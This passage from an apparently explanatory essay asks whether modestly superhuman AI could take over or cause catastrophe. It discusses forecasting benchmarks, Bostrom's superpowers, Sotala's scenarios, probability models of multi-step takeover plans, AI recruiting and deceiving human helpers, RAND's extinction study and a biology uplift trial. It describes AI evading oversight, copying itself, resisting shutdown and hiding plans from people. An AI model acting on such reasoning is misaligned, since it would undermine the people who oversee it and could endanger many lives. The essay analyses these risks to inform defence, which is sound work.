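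$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that they probably had.

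Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results thought the test was biased against AI, because it compares one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters.

Live competitions avoid the problem of old human scores. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus finished ahead of AI systems in all four quarters to mid-2025, though one lead was within the margin of error. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, against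 hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

AI now matches the best people at forecasting, but it hasn't far surpassed them as it did in chess. On some questions, there may be little room to improve. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, reliably beat the market price on ForecastBench questions where they could see it. But AI systems reached the human level only this year, so it is too early to know whether their scores will plateau there.

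The AI systems' strength is again speed. *Telling the Future* estimates that an AI can do a week of its author's research in half an hour, and describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Their judgement is less impressive, especially on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AI is behind top superforecasters at these. This weakness matters for power because anyone planning to seize it has to predict how other people would respond to each move.

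### People with AI tools

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who have AI, in which case better AI would make both more capable. Grace makes the same point with art: an AI artist would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but hardly faster than a person with an image generator in late 2022. She allows that an AI working by itself would keep some advantages, mainly in quick exchanges and fast-changing situations, whereas someone making one large financial decision loses very little by stopping to find a calculator.

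Hackenburg and colleagues didn't compare AI with people using AI. They disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. A debater who could paste in the AI's replies would presumably have been about as persuasive as the AI. In forecasting, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, and top forecasters already use AI for research.

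This is reassuring as long as the tools do what their users want. If a person with AI does better than a person without it only because the AI does most of the work, then people depend on the AI to act in their interests. If a widely used model turned out to be misaligned, many of the people trying to stop it would be relying on copies of it for advice. They would need other tools that were nearly as good and that they had better reason to trust.

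As Grace expected, the benefits for now go to owners and customers. The Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder who says hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and reports that another company has worked for the British government.

### Would the same argument condemn corporations?

Grace tests the case for AI risk by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match human values, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals. They can also do far more than any individual, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, we would expect them to take control of the future from humanity. Corporations do cause real problems, but few people consider them an existential threat, so she concludes that the argument must be leaving something out.

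The East India Company is a partial exception. This trading corporation conquered much of India with an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers, but the British government could still regulate it and eventually took over its territories.

The most obvious difference between corporations and AIs is that corporations consist of people. A company can't do anything its staff all refuse to do, and eliminating humanity would mean eliminating its own employees and customers. Staff also change jobs, complain to regulators and give documents to journalists, so a large company would struggle to keep a plot against everyone else secret. Nor can a company copy itself as an AI can. A firm with one brilliant team has to spend years hiring and training to get a second.

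Grace anticipates the reply about people and two others, that corporations aren't smart enough and that they aren't coherent enough. Anyone worried about AI with only a modest advantage should be wary of the reply about smartness. Like a corporation, a large population of human-level AIs would have many minds, none smarter than a person. If corporations are safe because they aren't smart enough, such AIs might be safe too.

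The reply about people avoids this problem, but it makes the danger depend on how much AIs still need people. Today's systems need people to run power stations, make chips and pay the bills, and developers can read much of what the systems write to one another. Some of the restraints on corporations therefore still apply to them. Those restraints would weaken as companies replaced employees with AIs, even if the AIs became no more intelligent.

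### How large a gap would be enough?

Chess handicaps measure how much skill can make up for a shortage of resources. A grandmaster can start without a queen and still beat a beginner, but can't do that against another grandmaster. Nobody has a similar measure for politics or war.

The persuasion results give a rough measure of the AI's advantage on one narrow task. The AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points per conversation, and the elite debaters moved them by 8.3. If the effects simply add up, a campaign using debaters could match one using the AI by holding about 55% more conversations. That advantage wouldn't make up for having a hundredth of the other side's access to voters.

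A small lead can be worth much more when the contest repeats. Suppose a weaker side has $a$ units of resources and a stronger side has $b$. In each round one unit changes hands, and the weaker side wins with probability $p$. Its chance of eventually taking everything is

$$P = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^a}{1 - \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{a+b}}$$

A modest advantage in skill can overcome a deficit of 99 to 1. If the weaker side starts with 10 units against 990 and the two sides are equally skilled, the formula reduces to $a/(a+b)$, and the weaker side has a 1% chance of winning. That chance rises to 33% if it wins 51% of rounds and to 87% if it wins 55%.

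But the result depends on the stronger side continuing to play without learning anything, and on the weaker side keeping what it wins. If the weaker side had to stake everything it had on each round, it would need to win about seven times in a row. Even with a 55% chance of winning each round, its chance of doing that would be only about 2%. Real opponents can also refuse to play, change the rules or take the winnings back.

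Financial markets are probably the closest real example of greater intelligence bringing greater power. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This 55,000-fold increase is one of the best returns in the market's history, so luck probably played a part, and bets that pay well at $35 may not be available at $35 million. Other traders could not easily tell that they were betting against an AI, but the money went to the developer.

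The intelligence advantage an AI would need depends heavily on the kind of contest. A slight advantage might be enough if it could make and keep many small gains unnoticed. It would need a far larger one to win a single open confrontation with people who control the hardware, and perhaps no advantage in intelligence alone would be enough. Researchers have measured AI's advantage over people in short conversations and in forecasts with clear answers. They have no comparable measurements for long-term strategy or politics, and they don't know how much better than people an AI could become at either.

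## Which abilities would be enough, and would the missing ones protect us?

An AI might be better than any human at breaking into computers but poor at predicting how a government would react. Its weaknesses would make us safer only if it couldn't work around them. People often work around theirs by learning the skill they lack, paying someone who has it, or persuading a friend to help, and an AI might do the same.

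### Bostrom's six superpowers

*Cognitive Superpowers*, a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists six skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take over the world.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategy | Achieving distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruiting people, talking its way out of confinement, influencing states |
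| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power, escaping confinement, hijacking infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

He argues that an AI would not need all six at the start. An AI that could make itself more intelligent could then acquire the other five. One that excelled at strategy and persuasion could acquire the abilities it lacked less directly, for example by getting human researchers to choose it as the system to improve.

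This applies less to an AI with a modest advantage, because Bostrom is describing an AI with no rivals and sets a very high standard for "super". Grace explains in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that was better at hacking than everyone on Earth put together could presumably get most other things it wanted. An AI slightly better than the best human hackers would be in much the same position as they are today, able to steal money and secrets but not in control of the world.

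An AI can still use ordinary skills to gain others, though less efficiently. Money is the easiest thing to exchange for other skills. One member of the reading group imagined an AI that could only trade shares, but did it so well that it made trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on developing more general AI. Another member replied that the world would close its stock markets before it let one trader win that much. That objection applies only to an AI whose winnings are conspicuous. An AI that made $50 million a year would stand out no more than a small hedge fund, and $50 million pays for a lot of programmers, lawyers and laboratory time.

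Self-improvement takes more skill. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, a forum post that asks why no person has ever taken over the world, points out that an AI built like today's models would have to be as good as a machine-learning engineer to improve itself. At first, it would also progress only about as fast as an engineer. A single human-level AI working on its own design would therefore be like one more employee at an AI company. Millions of copies could make progress much faster, but that advantage would come from their number.

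It's also unclear whether an AI could have one of the six skills and lack the rest. Bostrom imagines an engineering AI that can only design new molecular machines, but doubts that such a narrow system would work. To excel at technology research, it might have to understand what its users wanted, predict how its designs would behave in the real world, cope with unexpected faults and get hold of materials. Benthall adds that hacking depends partly on predicting how computer networks will behave, and social manipulation partly on predicting how people will.

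If the skills are that closely connected, a very narrow AI could achieve less than its best test scores suggest, and an AI that kept improving at one skill would soon improve at the others too. But models in 2026 can write excellent code while showing poor judgement about which research is worth doing, so the connection can't be very close.

### Several routes and a lower bar

Bostrom's AI needs so many abilities because it aims to dominate the world. In the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala asked what an AI would need to achieve something less than that. His summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), proposes looking for "crucial capabilities" instead of superintelligence. These are particular skills that would let an AI do enormous damage. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and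 biological warfare, and expects that there are others.

Sotala thinks an AI needs to surpass us only in the abilities that matter for doing harm. This is his reply to some critics who dismiss superintelligence on the grounds that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so an AI can't simply have more of it than we do.

He doesn't say how good an AI would have to be at any of these skills, because that depends on the defences it would face. Skill at designing pathogens is less dangerous in a world that can detect an outbreak early and make vaccines quickly. He also notes that whoever is authorised to launch a nuclear power's arsenal could use that access to start a world war without any superhuman abilities.

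Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for the ability to cause a global catastrophe, which he defines as serious damage to human well-being, with ten million or more deaths. Covid-19, caused by a virus with no intelligence, probably killed more people than that. An AI could meet this standard even if it were destroyed soon after it attacked and couldn't keep anything it gained.

"Disjunctive" means that any one of several things could lead to disaster. Sotala wrote the chapter partly in answer to people who reject the usual takeover story because it contains so many specific details. He accepts this objection to any single story, but says there are many different ones. An AI might become dangerous through a sudden leap in intelligence, through one crucial capability or through a gradual shift of power. It might escape, or its owners might release it. There might be one such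 AI or hundreds. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he says the routes can also combine, since an AI that had gained power gradually might later find a way to become much more powerful all at once.

Sotala calls one of his scenarios "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many developers build misaligned AIs that are not very capable, and none is close to being able to take over the world. Each AI reasons that another may soon be stronger, so it acts now, even though it will probably fail. People eventually contain all of them, but some do catastrophic damage first.

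Sotala shows that ruling out one route to an AI takeover doesn't rule out the others. But a long list of routes proves little if none of them would work, so someone still has to estimate how likely each one is to succeed.

### Chains and alternatives

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a rogue AI that could, in theory, evade oversight, copy itself, resist being shut down and cripple infrastructure with a huge cyberattack. If an AI has to do all of these things, each one it adds to the list makes success less likely. Suppose that a plan has ten steps, that each has a 90% chance of success, and that all ten must succeed. The chance that the plan works is

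$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

A plan with ten independent steps will probably fail even if each step has a 90% chance of success. If one of those steps has only a 10% chance, the whole plan has about a 4% chance, and it can't have more than 10% however easy the other steps are. This is the best argument that an AI's missing abilities would protect us, since one serious weakness could ruin a plan that otherwise suited the AI perfectly.

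Now suppose that there are five different routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of success, and that any one of them would be enough. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{5} \approx 41\%$$

Each route will probably fail, but people have to block all five. This calculation assumes that someone or something tries every route. An AI that people catch and delete on its first attempt can't try the other four, though other AIs might.

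Both calculations also assume that the steps or routes are *independent*, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. They probably aren't, because a very capable AI would tend to succeed at all of them and an alert government would tend to block all of them. If the ten steps always succeeded or failed together, the plan would have a 90% chance of working. If the steps failed in different circumstances, so that one of them always failed, it would have no chance. For the five routes, the chance that at least one works could be as low as 10%, if they all worked in the same circumstances, or as high as 50%, if no two ever did. We therefore can't conclude much from the individual probabilities until we know how the steps and routes are connected.

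The most important connection between routes is a step they all share. Suppose every route required an AI to stay hidden for a year, and it had a 10% chance of doing so. The total risk could then never exceed 10%, even with a hundred routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that one pathway, but that conclusions about the overall risk require looking at the alternatives and the weaknesses they share. Defenders can usually achieve more by working on a shared step than on one that matters to only one route.

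Real plans also have more than ten steps. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* suspects that most ambitious people fail because of bad luck, not because they meet an obstacle nobody could overcome. He imagines a path to power with a thousand obstacles, each of which has a 1% chance of ending the attempt. The chance of getting past all of them is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.004\%$$

or about one in 23,000. The commenter suggests that if people built a thousand human-level AIs that wanted to conquer the world, maybe one would succeed. On these numbers, the chance that any of them would is only about 4%. With a million independent attempts, success would be almost certain, although people would have plenty of opportunity to respond to the failures.

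### Hacking and reliability

Researchers can measure how well current systems do at some of these steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests how far a model can get through an attack whose steps include breaking in, stealing passwords and moving between machines. In 2026 the institute found that the strongest models could sometimes complete such an attack. The simulated networks lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have, so the tests are better evidence that models can carry out a long attack than that they can do so undetected.

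To carry out a plan in which every step has to work, an AI must be reliable at all of them. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it has a 0.1% chance of completing ten steps in a row. At an 80% success rate the chance is 11%, and at 99% it is 90%.

METR publishes time horizons for both 50% and 80% success, and the second is always shorter. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of nearly five hours but an 80% horizon of only about half an hour. The margins of error were wide, and horizons have since grown, but the size of the gap is informative. Suppose that a model ran the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon:

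$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

For Opus 4.5 it was about a tenth, so the model's failures can't all have been random slips that become more likely as a task gets longer. It completed some tasks that take a person many hours and failed at some much shorter ones, probably because it was bad at those kinds of tasks.

This matters because an AI can fix some failures by trying again. If it fails at a step half the time by chance, allowing five attempts at each step raises its chance of completing one step to 97%, and of completing ten to 73%. If it fails because it can't do that kind of task, more attempts will probably fail too. METR's figures suggest that much of the unreliability was of this second kind.

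An AI can also try again only when a failure doesn't harm its plan. It can rerun a program that fails, but a person who refuses to help it may go to the police. So an unreliable AI could still find security holes by making thousands of attempts on its own computer, but it would need to be much more reliable to use them inside a monitored network.

### Getting the missing ability from people

An AI that can't do something may be able to find a person who can. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would need almost no physical abilities, because "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough to finish its secret preparations. He illustrates this with a scenario by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into a primitive molecular machine and orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories. It then persuades or pays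 someone to mix them, and uses the resulting machine to build better ones. Bostrom observes that much of the plan needs only human intelligence. People on the internet talk strangers into following simple instructions every day.

Human helpers couldn't supply every ability in the scenario. Since Bostrom wrote, AI has become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, and researchers now use it to design new proteins. But nobody has turned this into anything like a general-purpose molecular factory. An AI couldn't get that technology by hiring people, no matter how many, because no human has it.

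People can supply many of the things that a system running on a server lacks: hands, bank accounts, legal identities, local knowledge and any expertise that humans already have. Suppose the weak step in the ten-step plan is physical work, and hiring someone raises its chance of success from 10% to 80%. The plan's overall chance of success then rises from about 4% to 31%.

But every helper is also a risk. If a plan needs 20 people, and each has a 5% chance of telling someone about it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is

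$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

An AI could reduce this risk as criminals do, by telling each person as little as possible. This works for simple errands, such as delivering a parcel without knowing what is in it, but people doing skilled work are more likely to understand what they are working on.

Another commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* notes that anyone who builds an army has to stop the soldiers from stealing supplies, defecting or overthrowing their commander. If an AI's copies were completely loyal to a shared aim, it could put them in the few positions where betrayal would be disastrous and use people everywhere else. It would then avoid much of the problem of trust without needing a robot for every job.

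An AI often wouldn't need to deceive anyone to gain access, because its owners would grant it. Sotala lists reasons they might, including profit, ideology, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation, such as when they are dying and hope it will find a cure. He also describes an AI that has no formal authority but decides what a company does, because its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

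### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, tried to work out what an AI would need to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they counted only complete extinction.

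They concluded that nuclear war would probably not be enough, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and there are too few weapons to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The researchers thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100%, and that an AI could spread it worldwide. The pathogens would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves as soon as they heard the news.

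The third possibility was deliberate global warming. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would be enough. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", though RAND's researchers were unsure what AI would contribute.

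Vermeer says that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people

He writes that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail in its attempt. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

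None of the four abilities requires an AI to be better than people at everything, so the study doesn't suggest that only a superintelligence could cause extinction. It does, however, describe all four as necessary. An AI might also combine several methods, so that each would have to do less. According to The Sociable, the report gives the example of a pathogen that wouldn't have to kill more than 99% of people because nuclear weapons would strike the places where the survivors live.

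The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the researchers used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing extinction. The group also objects that RAND considered only three methods, when a more intelligent system might find others.

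One reader replied that RAND had chosen to study extinction and that losing control is a different question. That is fair, but it means the study doesn't show how hard it would be for an AI to take control. Rotterdam is a poor guide too. The Dutch surrendered because a German army was already in their country and could bomb more cities. An AI that killed as many people with one cyberattack would have no army to accept the surrender, and people would probably respond by switching off many computers. Taking control would require far fewer deaths than extinction, but an AI would have to be able to keep threatening people after the first attack.

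### Electricity, chips and repair

Of RAND's four requirements, the ability to carry on without people is probably the one today's AI is furthest from meeting. In the pathogen scenario, the RAND researchers expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down". *How dangerous is human-level AI?* likewise argues that if an AI no more intelligent than a person killed everyone, it would soon have to keep the power on and replace broken hard drives by itself.

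Electricity would be the first problem. Power stations need fuel deliveries, operators and repair crews, and people usually have to go out to fix failed parts of the grid. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer, but its equipment would wear out. For illustration, if a tenth of its machines failed each year and nobody repaired them, fewer than half would still work after seven years. A higher or lower failure rate would change only how long the decline took.

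Replacing the machines would be much harder than running them. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on equipment that only one company, in the Netherlands, knows how to make. That company relies on thousands of suppliers for parts and materials such as lenses, lasers and chemicals. An AI might know everything ever written about making chips and still be unable to produce one, because it would need the factories and the workers or robots to run them.

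Hired helpers can't solve this problem for an AI that plans to kill everyone, because the plan kills the helpers too. The problem also limits nearly every route, because whatever weapon an AI used, it would need electricity afterwards to survive and to deal with the remaining people. For now, this is a strong reason to doubt that an AI with a modest advantage could exterminate humanity and continue to exist.

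An AI's need for people is a much weaker reason to feel safe in general. It gives the AI a motive to keep people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and builders, but that dependence has seldom led them to share power. People could threaten to stop maintaining the machines, but they would have to act together, and if they followed through, they would lose hospitals, payments and food deliveries that ran on the same electricity.

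Dependence on people also wouldn't deter an AI that didn't care whether it survived, or one that wrongly believed it could manage without us. Either might launch an attack that led to its own destruction a few weeks later. The attack could still kill many millions of people, enough to meet Sotala's lower threshold.

The protection will also weaken over time if companies build robots that can do physical work. RAND has warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". A robot that can carry boxes is still a long way from one that can maintain a chip factory, but companies want robots that can do harder work because repair crews and factory staff are expensive. An AI that understood its dependence on people might therefore only need to wait while people built those robots for commercial reasons, just as Karnofsky expects them to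 increase the number of AI copies.

We could judge how much protection remains by asking how long the world's power stations, data centres and chip factories would keep working if everybody stayed at home. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, governments in many countries told electricity grid workers to keep going to work. If the grids could run for a year while those workers stayed at home, an AI would no longer need them either.

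## Could such AI cause a catastrophe without seizing power itself?

An AI that depends on people to keep its servers running could still help someone kill a great many people. Someone with the motive, the money and the ability to do the physical work may lack only the expertise, which the AI could provide. The AI would not need aims of its own or a plan for surviving afterwards. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that people with this kind of help are a more immediate danger than superintelligence and should get attention first.

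### The mind and its means

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, separates the mind that makes decisions from the "peripheral systems" it uses to change the world, which include weapons, laboratories and words. A brilliant mind that can't communicate or touch anything is harmless, but destructive means are dangerous even when a mediocre mind controls them, or when no mind does, as with smallpox. Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus he controlled killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos remarks that Stalin, with the same brain, could not have done this in Switzerland.

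Sotos calls software a *savant* if it greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are both savants, which are an extreme case of uneven abilities. He argues that for any given weapon, a person with a savant will become a threat before a superintelligence does, because software that excels only in the dangerous domain should arrive before software that excels in virtually all of them. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it, but Sotos would worry first about people who would make one willingly.

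AI hasn't developed quite as he expected. Many of the systems that now alarm biosecurity specialists are general-purpose language models, which learned biology along with many other subjects. A model could therefore gain a dangerous skill and broad competence at the same time. But these models aren't superintelligent either, and people who want to misuse them don't need to wait for smarter ones.

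### How many people could do it?

Sotos supports his argument with a simple model. Suppose that $N$ people are each able to end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability $P$ of doing it in any given year. The median time until one of them does is

$$T = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)}$$

If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median remaining lifetime is 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it is 23 years. Adding a superintelligence that is exactly as likely to end civilisation as one biologist shortens the median by 28 days in the first case and by less than seven hours in the second. The "unimportance" in the paper's title refers to how small these reductions are.

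The result depends on counting a superintelligence as one more biologist. Sotos also considers a much more murderous one, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to about 50,000 biologists. He replies that a world with 50,000 people able to end civilisation is closer and more probable than software that wants to kill us. But in his example with 3,000 biologists, adding this superintelligence would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. It would add little risk only if people were already nearly certain to end civilisation. Sotos gives the example of people having a 99% chance of doing so within 20 years, in which case nothing else could add more than one percentage point.

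He does think the number of capable people may be large. About 180,000 scientists published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them could create a civilisation-ending plague, and each had the same one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the median would be less than four years. But then the chance of getting from 2015 to 2026 without such a plague would have been only

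$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{180{,}000 \times 11} \approx 14\%$$

We may have been lucky, but more likely far fewer people have the ability, or those who have it are less inclined to use it. Sotos calls this part of his paper speculative.

A more modest claim still holds without his numbers. If AI let ten times as many people cause a catastrophe, and the newcomers were as likely to do it as the people who already could, the expected wait for one would fall to a tenth. The newcomers might well be more likely to do it, because someone who got a virologist's abilities from a chatbot wouldn't have gone through the many years of training in which colleagues get to know you and you build a career you could lose.

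Few people at present have both the motive and the skill to carry out a biological attack. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it, and that "they're busy". Those who do want to seldom have the expertise or resources for a biological attack. The article also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people the intelligence they lack.

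Several specialists who spoke to the Irish Times in September 2026 mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo's trains in 1995. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. A competent adviser might matter most to groups like this. The newspaper also describes University of Cambridge research showing that Boko Haram militants used several chatbots for weapons engineering as well as propaganda. The weapons were explosives, which can't spread from person to person, but the research shows that violent groups are willing to ask AI for help.

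### The laboratory trial

Researchers can test whether AI can supply the missing skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

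A random half of the participants could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Nobody taught either group the procedures, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Almost everyone had expected a higher success rate and a larger effect.

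| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This is good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. So few people succeeded that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without it), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

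Whether this result will last depends partly on why AI helped so little. If the participants failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, a better chatbot won't help them much. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which gives this explanation some support. But the models also gave bad advice. In the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, also found that the advice was frequently incorrect. Developers can reduce that problem by training better models, so the result may not hold for long.

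Users can also fail to get the best answers a model can give. The Hindustan Times describes a written test of how to fix failed virology experiments, on which leading experts averaged 22%. Novices with AI averaged 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices might have scored about twice as high by copying a good model's answers. Better interfaces or more practice could narrow this gap without any improvement in the models.

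The trial wasn't designed to test the worst case, and it didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention.

### What developers say about newer models

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out is weaker than having shown that a novice could do it, and the trial suggests that most novices would have failed with the models of that summer.

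By September 2026 those models were more than a year old, and the companies were more worried. According to the Irish Times, all three were expanding their tests of biological risk and vetting people who wanted access to the most advanced capabilities. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said he expected a shock in biology like the one that Anthropic's Mythos model had caused in cybersecurity. He thought a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year" was possible, but didn't give a probability.

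Developers face a difficulty because the knowledge that helps someone make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge that helps someone make a weapon. Making AI more obedient doesn't solve this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that people can carry out a plan with an AI only if it reliably does what they want. They conclude that many current methods for aligning AI with its users plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. Their paper is mainly about AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities, but they think a milder version of this trade-off might exist today. A model that refuses harmful requests avoids some of this risk, as long as nobody can remove or bypass the refusals.

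### Making other dangers worse

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without anyone using it to cause one. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more probable or leaves us less able to respond to one, even if it wouldn't be a catastrophe by itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's future directly but could push governments into building or using worse weapons.

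Nuclear war is the clearest case. Two nuclear powers racing to develop AI may come to see each other as enemies, and a race that turned military would make a first strike more likely. AI might also help one side protect its own secrets and read the other's. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects the other to be able to hit back. If software became good enough at finding hidden missiles and submarines, a frightened government might strike while it still could. The software would only have to be good at analysing data, and people would decide whether to strike.

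Even a small effect on a large risk can matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. Over 50 years that adds up to

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

If AI raised the yearly chance by a tenth, to 1.1%, the total would be

$$1 - 0.989^{50} \approx 42.5\%$$

AI would have added three percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war. It would be almost impossible to prove afterwards that AI had made the difference.

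Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a similar effect on institutions. The systems that choose what people see on social media are designed to hold their attention, and content that makes people angry does this well. The two researchers argue that this polarises the public and makes politicians less willing to compromise, so it becomes harder to pass laws about any serious danger. In a pandemic, people who distrust the authorities may refuse vaccines or ignore quarantines. International defences are already weak. Ord noted that the UN convention banning biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

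None of this requires human-level AI, and much of it was already happening when Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote. But they set out only to show that these causal pathways exist, not to measure how large the effects are. Researchers still disagree about how much social media contributes to polarisation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately say little about how AI could reduce the same risks, such as by speeding up vaccine research, so we can't tell from their paper whether the net effect is good or bad. By their definition, radio and oil have probably been existential risk factors too, since both made great-power wars more destructive.

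Surveillance is different, because they think it could lead to an existential catastrophe in its own right. Facial recognition cameras and software that sorts through messages help a government find its opponents before they organise. If a repressive regime used such tools to take control of the world and make itself impossible to overthrow, humanity would survive but lose most of its potential. A regime would need much more than software to get that far, but once in power, it might be able to watch its citizens with software not much better than today's.

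### Why institutions serve people

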